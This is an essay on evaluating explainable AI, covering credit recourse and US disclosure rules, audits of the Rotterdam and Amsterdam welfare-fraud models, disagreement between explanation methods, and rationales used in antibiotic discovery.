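Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest altered applicant, and use a causal model to calculate what else the action would change. Counting those other changes can also make the advice less demanding. In one of their examples, people who earn more also save more, so an applicant needs a salary rise of $10,000. If the calculation kept her savings fixed, she would need a rise of $25,000. But the method requires knowing how the features affect each other, and a lender rarely does.

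### What American lenders must disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. They do not require counterfactuals. It isn't enough to state that she failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The commentary also allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against her, so "length of residence" is acceptable.

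The commentary describes two ways of choosing the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The table above uses this comparison if its average person is the average applicant. Or the lender may compare her with applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants average an income of 4, 1.5 missed payments and 1.5 years at their address, which gives exactly 5 points. Compared with them, our applicant is 2 points behind on income, 1.5 on missed payments and 0.5 on years at her address. Income has moved from the least important reason to the most important, and either list would comply.

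The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars about complex models in 2022 and 2023. They said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complicated to understand, and can't tick the closest item on a sample form if that wasn't the real reason. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

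The withdrawal did not remove the duty, because the circulars only interpreted it. The requirement of specific reasons is in the statute and in Regulation B, and the changes to Regulation B that the Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination and special lending programmes, not the content of these notices. Lenders have lost an explicit warning about how the agency would apply the rule to complex models. (Supervisors also have separate requirements for how banks manage their models.)

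### What reasons and counterfactuals leave out

With the simple lender, an applicant who knows all the figures could work out from the reasons what would change the result, but with a more complex model she may not be able to. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions are complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to the change in the output. Linearity means that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

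The basic problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose a model scores applicants only on income, giving 1 point for an income of 3 and 3 points for the average income of 4. For an applicant with an income of 3, a complete attribution must be −2, however the score changes between those two incomes. The score might rise steadily, so that a small pay rise would help her. It might stay at 1 until just below 4, so that a small rise would make no difference, or it might dip at 3.5, so that a rise to that level would lower her score. If she learns only that her income lowered her score by two points, she can't tell which of these is true.

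Bilodeau and colleagues show that, if the possible models are varied enough, someone who uses such attributions may do no better than guessing when judging whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the model depends on the feature at all for inputs close to the applicant's. The theorems don't cover a model known to be linear, and they don't imply that attributions always mislead. But they mean that a lender can't directly turn a ranking of reasons for a neural network's output into advice. The lender has to try the changes on the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the question is clear.

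Counterfactuals avoid this problem because they come from trying changes on the model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) identify others in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A change in a feature may not correspond to any clear action, and a change that is easy for one person may be impossible for another. The lender cannot tell from its data who can make the change. Two applicants may have identical records, but one may be unable to work longer hours because she looks after a parent. To give better advice, a lender would need to know more about people's lives, and many people would rather not share that information.

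Barocas and colleagues also point out that following the advice may harm the applicant in other parts of her life. She might take a second job to get the loan and then have no time to finish a degree. Above all, a lender that chooses which few of many true facts to disclose has considerable power over the applicant. It could recommend the change that earns it the most money, or leave out the reason that would embarrass it. Telling her everything would remove that power, but it would also mean giving her the formula that the CJEU considered unintelligible.

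*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* objects more broadly that focusing on the algorithm disregards the social reality around the decision. Even if CK had learned exactly how her age and address affected her score, she could still have asked why a company should judge her by her address when she wants a €10 phone contract. A counterfactual wouldn't help answer that question, because it keeps the scoring rule fixed.

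### Testing whether the advice works

The easiest test is whether the stated change would produce the promised result. A program makes that change to each application, submits it to the model and records how often the answer changes. The test should cover the whole decision, because a lender may have other rules that the model doesn't include. This is especially difficult when a credit agency calculates the score and a phone operator decides what score is good enough. The agency can tell a customer how a change would move her score without knowing whether she would have got the contract.

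Feasibility is harder to test because the limits that programmers enter are guesses about people's lives, but applicants can be asked for their own limits. In *GAM Coach* (2023), Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues let people specify which features they could change and by how much, then computed a plan for an additive model like the one for pneumonia. The 41 participants preferred these personal plans to generic ones. This is useful evidence about what people want, but it doesn't show that anyone could carry out the plan.

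The advice also has to remain valid until the applicant has followed it, and lenders may retrain their models before then. If our lender raises the penalty for a missed payment from 3 points to 3.5, the applicant who has earned her two extra units scores 10 − 7 + 1 = 4, and the lender refuses her again. Advice to make the smallest change that would get her accepted is especially vulnerable to retraining because it takes her only just past the threshold.

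*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) presents a method for finding changes that would still work if the model's weights shifted by a limited amount. In the example, 2.5 more units of income would still be enough under the higher penalty, because 11 − 7 + 1 = 5. However, the applicant would have to earn an extra half unit, which she may turn out not to have needed. A lender could instead bear the risk of retraining by promising to approve anyone who makes the stated change within, say, a year. An evaluator can measure how well advice survives retraining by generating it with last year's model and checking it against this year's.

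### Whether people understand, contest or act

None of those tests involves the person reading the explanation. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for AI decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains*, Celar and Byrne (2023) tested how readers used counterfactuals and plain reasons for decisions about drinking and driving and about chemical safety. People found the counterfactuals more helpful, but counterfactuals improved their predictions of the system's decisions no more than reasons did. Counterfactuals did help more than reasons when people had to make the decisions themselves. This partly supports the CJEU's suggestion, though the participants were judging other cases and had not been refused anything.

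Studies that do put people in the position of applicants have mostly measured how fair the decision seems to them. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) described automated decisions about loans, insurance and other matters to participants, using four styles of explanation. The style affected how just people thought a decision was mainly when they could compare several styles, and a real applicant usually sees only one.

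In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about a loan decision. An explanation made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer to them. But a lender could raise both ratings without reversing any wrong refusals. A test of whether explanations help people contest decisions would have to count how many people object and how many objections are justified.

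The best evidence that people act on personal credit information comes from *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021), a field experiment on more than 400,000 Americans with student loans. A randomly chosen group received messages saying they could look up their credit score. They made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose slightly. A survey suggested that the messages corrected people who had overestimated their score. The experiment measured real behaviour, which is rare in this field. But the lender had not refused these people, and the experiment compared being told about a score with not being told, so it can't show whether reasons or counterfactuals work better.

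A lender could find out by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive reasons, a counterfactual or both, and counting how many spotted an error, how many contested the decision successfully, and how many reapplied and got the loan. These counts should be kept separate because the best explanation for one outcome may be the worst for another. Our applicant can't undo her missed payments, so a program designed to find recourse would leave them out and recommend a higher income. But if both missed payments were clerical errors, her correct score would be 7 and the lender should have approved her. She would be more likely to discover the errors from the list of reasons.

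## Auditors, journalists and claimants examining welfare-fraud models

Auditors and journalists usually ask how a model treats everybody and whether some groups bear more of its mistakes than others, whereas a refused customer asks about one decision. Welfare claimants have both kinds of question. A claimant under investigation wants to know why the city picked her, and organisations that represent claimants want to know whether the city should use such a model at all. Rotterdam and Amsterdam gave outsiders far more to examine than most governments do.

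### Rotterdam's risk score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by estimated risk of fraud, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. Some had to show bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes, and people could lose their benefits over small errors. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes the model as a set of 500 boosted trees, each with up to nine questions. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations, according to a Wired story republished by PS News (2023).

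The city's Court of Audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised the model in April 2021. It reported in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that nobody could trace the city's choices on ethical questions, and that recipients could not see what part the algorithm played in their invitation to a review. The court also warned that low literacy, one of the inputs, could act as a proxy and bias the results. Days later the trade union FNV and the civil-rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop profiling people until it was clear whether this could be lawful. Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021.

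### Running the model on altered people

The court had described a risk of bias, but measuring any bias required running the model. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom working with Wired, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam handed over everything needed to run its model (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). The city refused to release the training data and sent a file of charts instead, but the file's code accidentally included the real records, without names.

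Braun and colleagues first compared how often real groups landed among the highest-scoring 10 per cent. Then they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. The average effect of gender is

(1/n) Σ [ f(woman, cᵢ) − f(man, cᵢ) ]

where f is the model's score and cᵢ is everything else on record about person i. Women scored 0.01 higher than men in the real data, but 0.02 higher when only gender changed. So the model penalised women for being women, and other characteristics that tend to go with being a woman hid half of the penalty.

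Parents showed the opposite pattern. They appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers, but changing the data so that everyone had one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference came from things that go along with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Age alone had a much stronger effect than either, moving the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with young people scoring highest.

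Changing one input at a time can also understate a characteristic's effect on a model's scores. About 20 of the inputs concerned language, so changing one left the others in place. When Braun and colleagues changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. They also built whole profiles from characteristics already known to raise or lower the score. In that comparison, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man, but the profiles were chosen to show an extreme contrast rather than a typical one.

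Some of the altered records described people who are unlikely to exist, such as a pensioner with a toddler. The Shapley values shown to fraud analysts had a similar problem. Tests on synthetic records gave mostly similar results, which lends the findings some support, though those records were made to resemble the same data.

The training data had another fault that no explanation of a single score would have revealed. Age was the model's most important input, yet only 52 recipients in the data were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

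The model was also not very accurate. The city's evaluation found it 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks had found some irregularity in 21 per cent of recipients, so if the comparison refers to the share of investigations that find something, about 68 of every 100 people the model picked had done nothing wrong. One expert reviewer called its performance "essentially random guessing", which slightly understates how well it did.

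Wired wrote that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The altered copies support this directly for gender. The evidence for ethnicity is indirect and relies on language, which Rotterdam later accepted was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. But a higher score for a group does not show that the group was wrongly flagged more often. Braun and colleagues could not establish whether the model was wrong more often about women, parents or migrants, because that required the outcomes of the investigations, which they never received.

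### A good reason for every flag

Suppose a city's model flags every application with gaps in the income record. This reason sounds sensible, since a gap may hide undeclared work, and it accurately describes what the model computes. But foreign citizens in this city more often work for temp agencies, with unpaid weeks between contracts.

| | Dutch citizens | Foreign citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
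| Applications with a real problem | 100 | 100 |
| Explanation given to everyone flagged | Gaps in your income record | Gaps in your income record |
| Rightly flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 270 |
| Share of correct applications wrongly flagged | 10% | 30% |

Foreign citizens with nothing wrong in their applications are three times as likely to face an investigation. An auditor could read all 480 explanations and find nothing to object to. To see this disparity, she needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, what the investigations found, and how many people with correct applications the model did not flag. She also needs to run the model herself, on the same applications and on altered versions, to check the city's totals and find out what dropping the income record would change.

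### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam knew about such problems when it built Smart Check, which screened new welfare applications. Its developers chose an explainable boosting machine, the same readable type of model that doctors vetted in Münster. It used only 15 inputs, and none of them recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

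Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025), part of an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, tells what happened. The city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. These are the results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
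|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of those not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

By three of these measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and by the other it was harder on the Dutch, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures conflict because the share of applications that experts judged worth investigating differed. The table implies about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. If p is that share, e is the share of flags that are wrong and t is the share of problem applications the model catches, then the last row of the table equals

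[p / (1 − p)] × [e / (1 − e)] × t

Suppose the city made e and t equal for both groups, at 0.4 and 0.5. The formula then gives about 30 per cent for Dutch applicants and 50 per cent for the others. The city has to decide which inequality it minds most. Amsterdam chose to equalise the third row, because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. (The value of p depends on expert judgment, which may be biased too.)

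To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the opposite among the rest. This nearly removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and made the model worse for full-time parents compared with other applicants.

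Being able to read the model did little to reveal any of this. A curve for income shows how income affects the score, but not how incomes differ by nationality. The city found the bias by counting outcomes, which would also have worked with an unreadable model.

### The pilot, and the people who had said no

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. A threshold set too low could explain the extra investigations, but not the reversed bias. With so few applications, chance may have contributed.

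In the city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. It still lists more equal treatment among the model's advantages, and a citizen who relied on the register would not learn how the pilot went.

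Claimants' representatives had advised against the model before the pilot. In late 2021 the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, heard a detailed presentation about the model's inputs, the bias analysis and the effect on staff. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. The council considered the use of year of birth as a risk factor discriminatory, thought the model used too much personal data for the few irregularities it would find, and objected to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed potentially discriminatory inputs and continued the project.

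This case is a fair test of what an explanation can do for such a group. The council understood the model well enough to object to a specific input, and the developers acted on that objection. The council's other objections were about whether the city should have such a model, and explaining how the model worked could not have answered them.

Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, doubted that reweighting could make the model fair. According to the MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, he warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The totals that Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports covered eight characteristics one at a time, so the reporters couldn't use them to check for discrimination against such subgroups.

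In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with Deloitte. The work went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, according to the city's analysis. A former developer said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and he has a point, since nobody had held them to the same standard.

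The way Amsterdam let outsiders test its model may be the model's most useful legacy. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

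### What a flagged claimant could be told

*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), written by members of an independent advisory committee, illustrates another problem with Rotterdam's boosted trees by comparing two letters. If the city used a simple rule, it could write that it had selected someone because her age was between two limits and she had a certain type of housing. With boosted trees, it could only tell her how many trees out of the total had selected her on age and how many on housing. The committee thought the second letter made it practically impossible to object, and advised cities to use simpler models and to keep selecting some people at random, as a check on bias.

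The committee would allow age as a criterion, which Amsterdam's Participation Council had called discriminatory, but it rejected gender, postcode, low literacy and number of children. So the simpler letter would give claimants something definite to dispute, but people who take claimants' interests seriously would disagree about which criteria to dispute. Even a right to object may not persuade claimants to accept the model. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change the basic rejection among those affected.

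Besides reporting how many trees a boosted model contains, a city could use SHAP or LIME to tell a claimant which inputs mattered most. But it would have to choose a method, and another method might give her different reasons.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had run into it, and turned what these people meant by disagreement into measures. Take two invented explanations of one flagged application, where a plus means that the feature raised the score:

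| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income gaps (+) | Income gaps (+) |
| 2 | Savings (−) | Savings (+) |
| 3 | Earlier benefits (+) | Recent move (+) |
| 4 | Recent move (+) | Shared housing (+) |

Feature agreement is the share of the top features that both lists contain, here 3 of 4. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position (income gaps and savings, so 2 of 4), and sign agreement only those that push the same way (income gaps and recent move, also 2 of 4). Signed rank agreement requires both, which leaves 1 of 4. Two further measures, ordinary rank correlation and the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, use only the features the user cares about, wherever they rank. For income gaps, savings and recent move, both methods order all 3 pairs the same way. Agreement between the same two explanations therefore ranges from 1 of 4 to complete, depending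 on the measure.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets of tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed practitioners conflicting explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. Most had no principled way to decide. They chose a method they liked or a result that fitted their intuition, or said they didn't know.

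Two explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty, because they may measure different things, as the versions of the Shapley value do. They can also agree because they share a mistake. An engineer can test both explanations on the model, but a claimant whose letter gives only one doesn't know that the other listed her savings as a factor against her.

### Explanations from an opponent

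*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines how the ambiguity of post hoc explanations affects disputes over a model's decisions. Developers who explain a model to themselves want the truth and can discard an explanation that doesn't help. An agency explaining a decision to someone who may contest it would prefer that she not contest it. She can't check its explanation against a correct one, because a complicated model has no single correct post hoc explanation, and the model's owner can influence what explanations show. An examiner with full access to the model could detect a misleading explanation, but he could also test the model directly, so he hardly needs the agency's explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuited to their legal purposes in such disputes.

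A regulator could prescribe the explanation method in advance. That would prevent an agency from choosing the most convenient explanation case by case, though the claimant still couldn't verify the one she received. Claimants could also pool their explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this can take an enormous number of cases, especially when a model has many inputs (Rotterdam's had 315) and each explanation holds only for very similar people.

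Readable models are a better solution because the model itself is the explanation. But the owner still chooses which of several equally accurate models to publish, and Amsterdam's experience shows that much remains hidden in the data. Courts and data protection authorities can also demand the model and compare it with what the owner told people, as the EU's Court of Justice envisaged for credit scores.

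The Rotterdam investigation mostly supports Bordt and colleagues. The journalists learned about the model by running it, and would have learned little from the city's letters to claimants. But the city's own ranking of inputs had placed age far above all the others, and the journalists' tests confirmed its strong influence. An explanation from an interested party can therefore be a useful lead for someone able to check it. Owners and outsiders aren't always opponents, either, since Amsterdam's officials wanted to know about bias nearly as much as the journalists did.

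### What financial supervisors ask of banks

Bank supervisors are in a stronger position than claimants or journalists, because they can order a bank to open its files. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, sets out what supervisors ask for. Few rules mention explainability by name. Most requirements follow from guidance on model risk, the harm a bank may suffer from relying on a wrong or misused model. A bank has to document how a model works, have people who didn't build it validate it, monitor it in use and make the bank's management answerable for it. Its staff can't do these things well if none of them understand the model.

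According to the paper, SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals probably won't solve this, because their explanations can be inaccurate or unstable. It suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model where it performs better, as long as the bank assesses and controls the risks, for example through closer monitoring and human oversight. For models that set a bank's capital requirement, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of exposure, or set a minimum requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

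That compromise makes sense for a bank's own losses, which eventually show up in its accounts. It is less reassuring for customers, because a lender may never find out whom it wrongly refused. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions that list fairness alongside explainability, human oversight and testing. It is sensible to list fairness separately from explainability, because a bank could explain every refusal to its supervisor's satisfaction and still refuse creditworthy customers from one group three times as often as those from another.

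## Chemists searching for new antibiotics

Chemists looking for a new antibiotic care about a model only as a way to learn about molecules, whereas an auditor examines a model because somebody uses it to make decisions about people. The chemists want to know which compounds kill bacteria and which part of a compound's structure is responsible. Once they knew this, they would no longer need the model.

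A correct explanation of a model can help an auditor but mislead a chemist. If a welfare model penalises women for being women, an auditor needs an explanation that shows it. An antibiotic model might rate compounds highly because of a fragment that does nothing to bacteria. An explanation that points to the fragment is equally faithful, but a chemist who concludes from it that the fragment acts on bacteria will make useless compounds.

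The best-known attempt to learn chemistry from such explanations is *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, which Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues published in Nature in December 2023.

### From twelve million compounds to one class

*'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) describes how the team first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and sepsis. They also tested whether the compounds killed three types of human cell, since chemicals that kill bacteria can also be toxic to people.

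They trained graph neural networks on the results. Such a network represents a molecule as atoms linked by bonds, with a list of numbers for each atom. It repeatedly updates each list using the lists of the neighbouring atoms, so that after a few rounds the numbers reflect the surrounding structure. It then computes a score for the molecule from all the lists.

The team then had the networks score 12,076,365 compounds it had not tested. It kept the 3,646 with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, a novel structure and properties that suit a medicine. It computed explanations for 380 of these and, according to the Nature paper's abstract, tested 283 compounds in the laboratory.

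They concentrated on two compounds that shared a substructure. Both worked against bacteria that resist several drugs, including MRSA, the resistant form of *S. aureus*. Compound 1 also reduced MRSA in two mouse models, one of which was a difficult-to-treat thigh infection.

### The part of a molecule that still scores highly

The explanations are called rationales. A rationale is a small part of a molecule that the model still rates highly when it receives that part alone. *AdaptMol* (2025), which uses the same kind of search, requires a connected part S with

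|S| ≤ 20 and r(S) ≥ δ

where |S| is the size of the part, r(S) is the model's score for it and δ is a threshold.

A molecule has too many connected parts for the program to score them all, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from the whole molecule, and each move deletes a bond or a ring at the edge. For every possible deletion a from a part s, it records N(s, a), the number of times it has tried the deletion, and W(s, a), the total value of the results. It favours deletions with a high average value, W/N, but also tries ones it has rarely tried before, in case they give better results.

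Suppose a molecule of 30 atoms scores 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50. Deleting a chain of eight atoms lowers the score only to 0.88, so the search continues from there. Deleting a ring at the other end lowers it to 0.15, so the search tries other deletions. It may stop at 14 atoms that score 0.80 because every further deletion it tries lowers the score below 0.50. Those 14 atoms are the rationale. A smaller rationale could exist, because the search hasn't tried every combination of deletions.

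A rationale is easier to check than a Shapley value, because anyone with the model can submit the fragment and see the score. But a high score shows only that the fragment alone is enough to get one from the model, and another part of the same molecule might be enough too. The fragment may also be unlike any complete molecule in the training data, so its score can be unreliable, as with the $0 card payment.

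Antibiotics come in structural classes, such as the penicillins, whose members share a core and differ elsewhere. Chemists can predict such a class by grouping compounds that share a rationale, whereas scores only let them rank compounds individually. If one member turns out to be active, chemists can keep the core and vary the rest, for example to make the drug less toxic. Wong and Collins's team chose compounds 1 and 2 for closer study because the two shared a rationale.

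The rationale did not show how the compounds kill bacteria. In further studies, the team found that the compounds disrupt the pH gradient across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria need to store energy. MIT News quotes Wong as saying there is "pretty strong evidence" for this mechanism. Wong and Collins describe their models as "mechanism agnostic" because the models only learn to connect structures with outcomes.

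### Accurate networks that learned the wrong rule

Four years earlier, *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2019) had tested whether chemists could trust what they read out of such networks. A drug usually works by binding to a protein, and chemists want to know which fragments of the drug make it bind. No complete answer is available for real proteins, so the researchers made up 16 binding rules, such as "carbonyl and no phenyl" (two common chemical groups), and used each rule to label real molecules from a public database.

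To balance the data for a rule about groups A and B, the researchers included equal numbers of molecules with both, only A, only B and neither. They trained two kinds of graph network and tested them on held-out molecules. The networks were almost perfect, with an AUC close to 1 for every rule.

Then they used integrated gradients, the method that engineers apply to pixels, to give each atom an attribution. They scored the attributions with a second AUC, the fraction of pairs in which an atom in the rule ranks higher than an atom outside it. For groups that must be absent, they reversed the signs. If a molecule has six atoms in the rule and ten others, there are 60 pairs, and an attribution that ranks the rule's atom higher in 57 of them scores 0.95.

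One rule required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group. A network trained on it had an AUC of 0.995 for its predictions but only 0.7 for its attributions. The network gave one molecule that obeyed the rule a score of 0.97, but the attribution highlighted several atoms that had no part in the rule. The researchers altered those atoms and inserted a carbon next to them. The new molecule still contained all three groups, yet its score fell to 0.20.

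By following misplaced attributions in this way, McCloskey and colleagues found at least one such failure for every rule with poor attributions. The held-back data hadn't exposed these failures because the same fragments tended to occur together there, as with copyright tags in photographs. When the researchers made about 5,000 times as many test molecules by adding or removing up to two atoms or bonds, accuracy fell for almost every rule. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) found the same combination of high accuracy and poor attributions in models simpler than neural networks, including logistic regression and random forests.

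The last experiment came closer to a chemist's real problem. It concerned ADRB2, the protein that common asthma inhalers act on. According to one hypothesis, molecules bind to this protein if they have a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to a charged amine. The researchers labelled a set of real molecules as if this were true. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 1.0 on held-back molecules, but its attributions scored 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from a random order. Only the amine stood out consistently. A small change that broke the rule lowered the network's score for one molecule from 0.999 to 0.995.

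This result shows that the network could not learn the rule from these molecules even when every label followed it. A chemist would be unwise to expect the same network to reveal the rule when the labels come from noisy experiments. The experiment did not test the hypothesis about ADRB2, so the result is not evidence against it.

### When the explanation is at fault

When an attribution score is low, either the network or the attributions may be at fault, as when a heatmap poorly matches a radiologist's outline. McCloskey and colleagues assumed that their attributions were faithful. Their altered molecules support this assumption, since changes guided by the attributions caused the networks to make wrong predictions.

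Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, remove the ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 graph networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one chemical pattern, and they checked the networks on millions of real molecules without finding an error. If an explanation of one of these networks highlights the wrong atoms, the explanation must be wrong.

Integrated gradients did best of the seven methods, but for one pattern it still ranked some irrelevant atoms too high in about 15 per cent of molecules. For another pattern, the researchers built a second network that made the same predictions as the first but passed redundant messages between atoms. Integrated gradients then assigned some of the credit to atoms outside the pattern. A chemist who saw this could wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the rule. She can check whether it has by altering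 the molecule, as McCloskey and colleagues did.

Of the methods tested, SubgraphX is the most like the antibiotics search, because it also looks for an influential part of the molecule. It did not achieve perfect rankings for any of the 14 patterns. This is a reason for caution about rationales, but it doesn't settle whether they are reliable, because SubgraphX judges parts by Shapley values, not by the score of the part alone. Matuszek and colleagues also warn that networks built by hand can't show how common these failures are in trained ones.

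### What a laboratory experiment adds

None of these tests can show that an explanation is true of bacteria. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) acknowledge this limit of their own benchmark in *B-XAIC Dataset*. The benchmark has 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks with known rules, such as detecting boron or counting rings. It tests whether a method recovers the rule, but not whether the result gives chemical insight.

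If a ring that kills bacteria nearly always occurs with a harmless side chain in some training data, and the model has learned to predict antibacterial activity from the side chain, the search for a rationale returns the side chain rather than the ring.

| Compound | Model's score | Bacteria in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and side chain | 0.95 | Die |
| Side chain only | 0.90 | Survive |
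| Ring only | 0.10 | Die |

The rationale fits the model's scores, but the laboratory results show that it is wrong about the chemistry. Even so, chemists who pick compounds for their side chain will mostly get the ring as well, since the two usually occur together. Those compounds will work, and the chemists may credit the wrong fragment. They will also pass over compounds with only the ring, which may include the better drug. An active compound therefore confirms the model's prediction but not the explanation. To test the explanation, chemists have to test the two fragments separately, as in the second and third rows.

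In a planted-rule test, the researchers fill in the last column themselves, so they know the right answer for every molecule and can tell whether the model found it, but they learn nothing new about bacteria. In a laboratory test, the column records how bacteria respond to each compound. Chemists can learn something new from these results, but only about the compounds they have the resources to test, and the results don't show which fragment the model relied on.

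Laboratory results can also mislead, because some compounds interfere with the measurements in many screening tests and so look active when they aren't. A model trained on such results could correctly predict that these compounds will test positive, and a faithful explanation would highlight the fragment that causes the interference. Chemists keep lists of such fragments, and recognising them is one of the seven tasks in Proszewska and colleagues' benchmark.

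The evidence that compounds 1 and 2 work as antibiotics is much stronger than the evidence that the rationale explains why. Both compounds contain the rationale and both are active, as one would expect if the rationale were right, but they could also share some other feature that matters.

### How much the rationales contributed

The predictions and filters had reduced twelve million compounds to 3,646, or 0.03 per cent, before the team computed any rationales. Wong and Collins report that their approach substantially raised the share of tested compounds that were active, but that approach includes the predictions and filters as well as the rationales. Lynn Silver, an outside consultant who commented on the study for Nature, thought the system might well improve the odds "compared with random screening". Selecting by predicted score alone might also beat random screening, so that comparison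 can't isolate the value of the explanations.

The abstract of the Nature paper gives more direct evidence. Among the compounds the team tested, the active ones were concentrated in the classes that came from rationales. This suggests that rationales helped, but members of a class resemble each other, so if one is active, the others are more likely to be active too. Chemists might have gained as much by sorting the high-scoring compounds into classes by eye, without asking which part of each compound the model responded to.

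A fairer comparison would give the same laboratory budget to each of three ways of choosing from the 3,646 compounds: by highest score, from families grouped by ordinary chemical similarity, and from families grouped by rationale. It would count the new active classes each method finds, because ten active compounds from one family are less useful to chemists than one from each of ten families.

In 2020 Collins's laboratory discovered halicin, another antibiotic candidate, without rationales. It used a graph network trained on 2,335 compounds, and *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* calls the study a landmark. Wong presents the method for explaining predictions as one of the additions made since then. So a score can be enough to find an active compound. Wong's rationales probably helped less with finding active compounds than with grouping them into a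 class that chemists could study.

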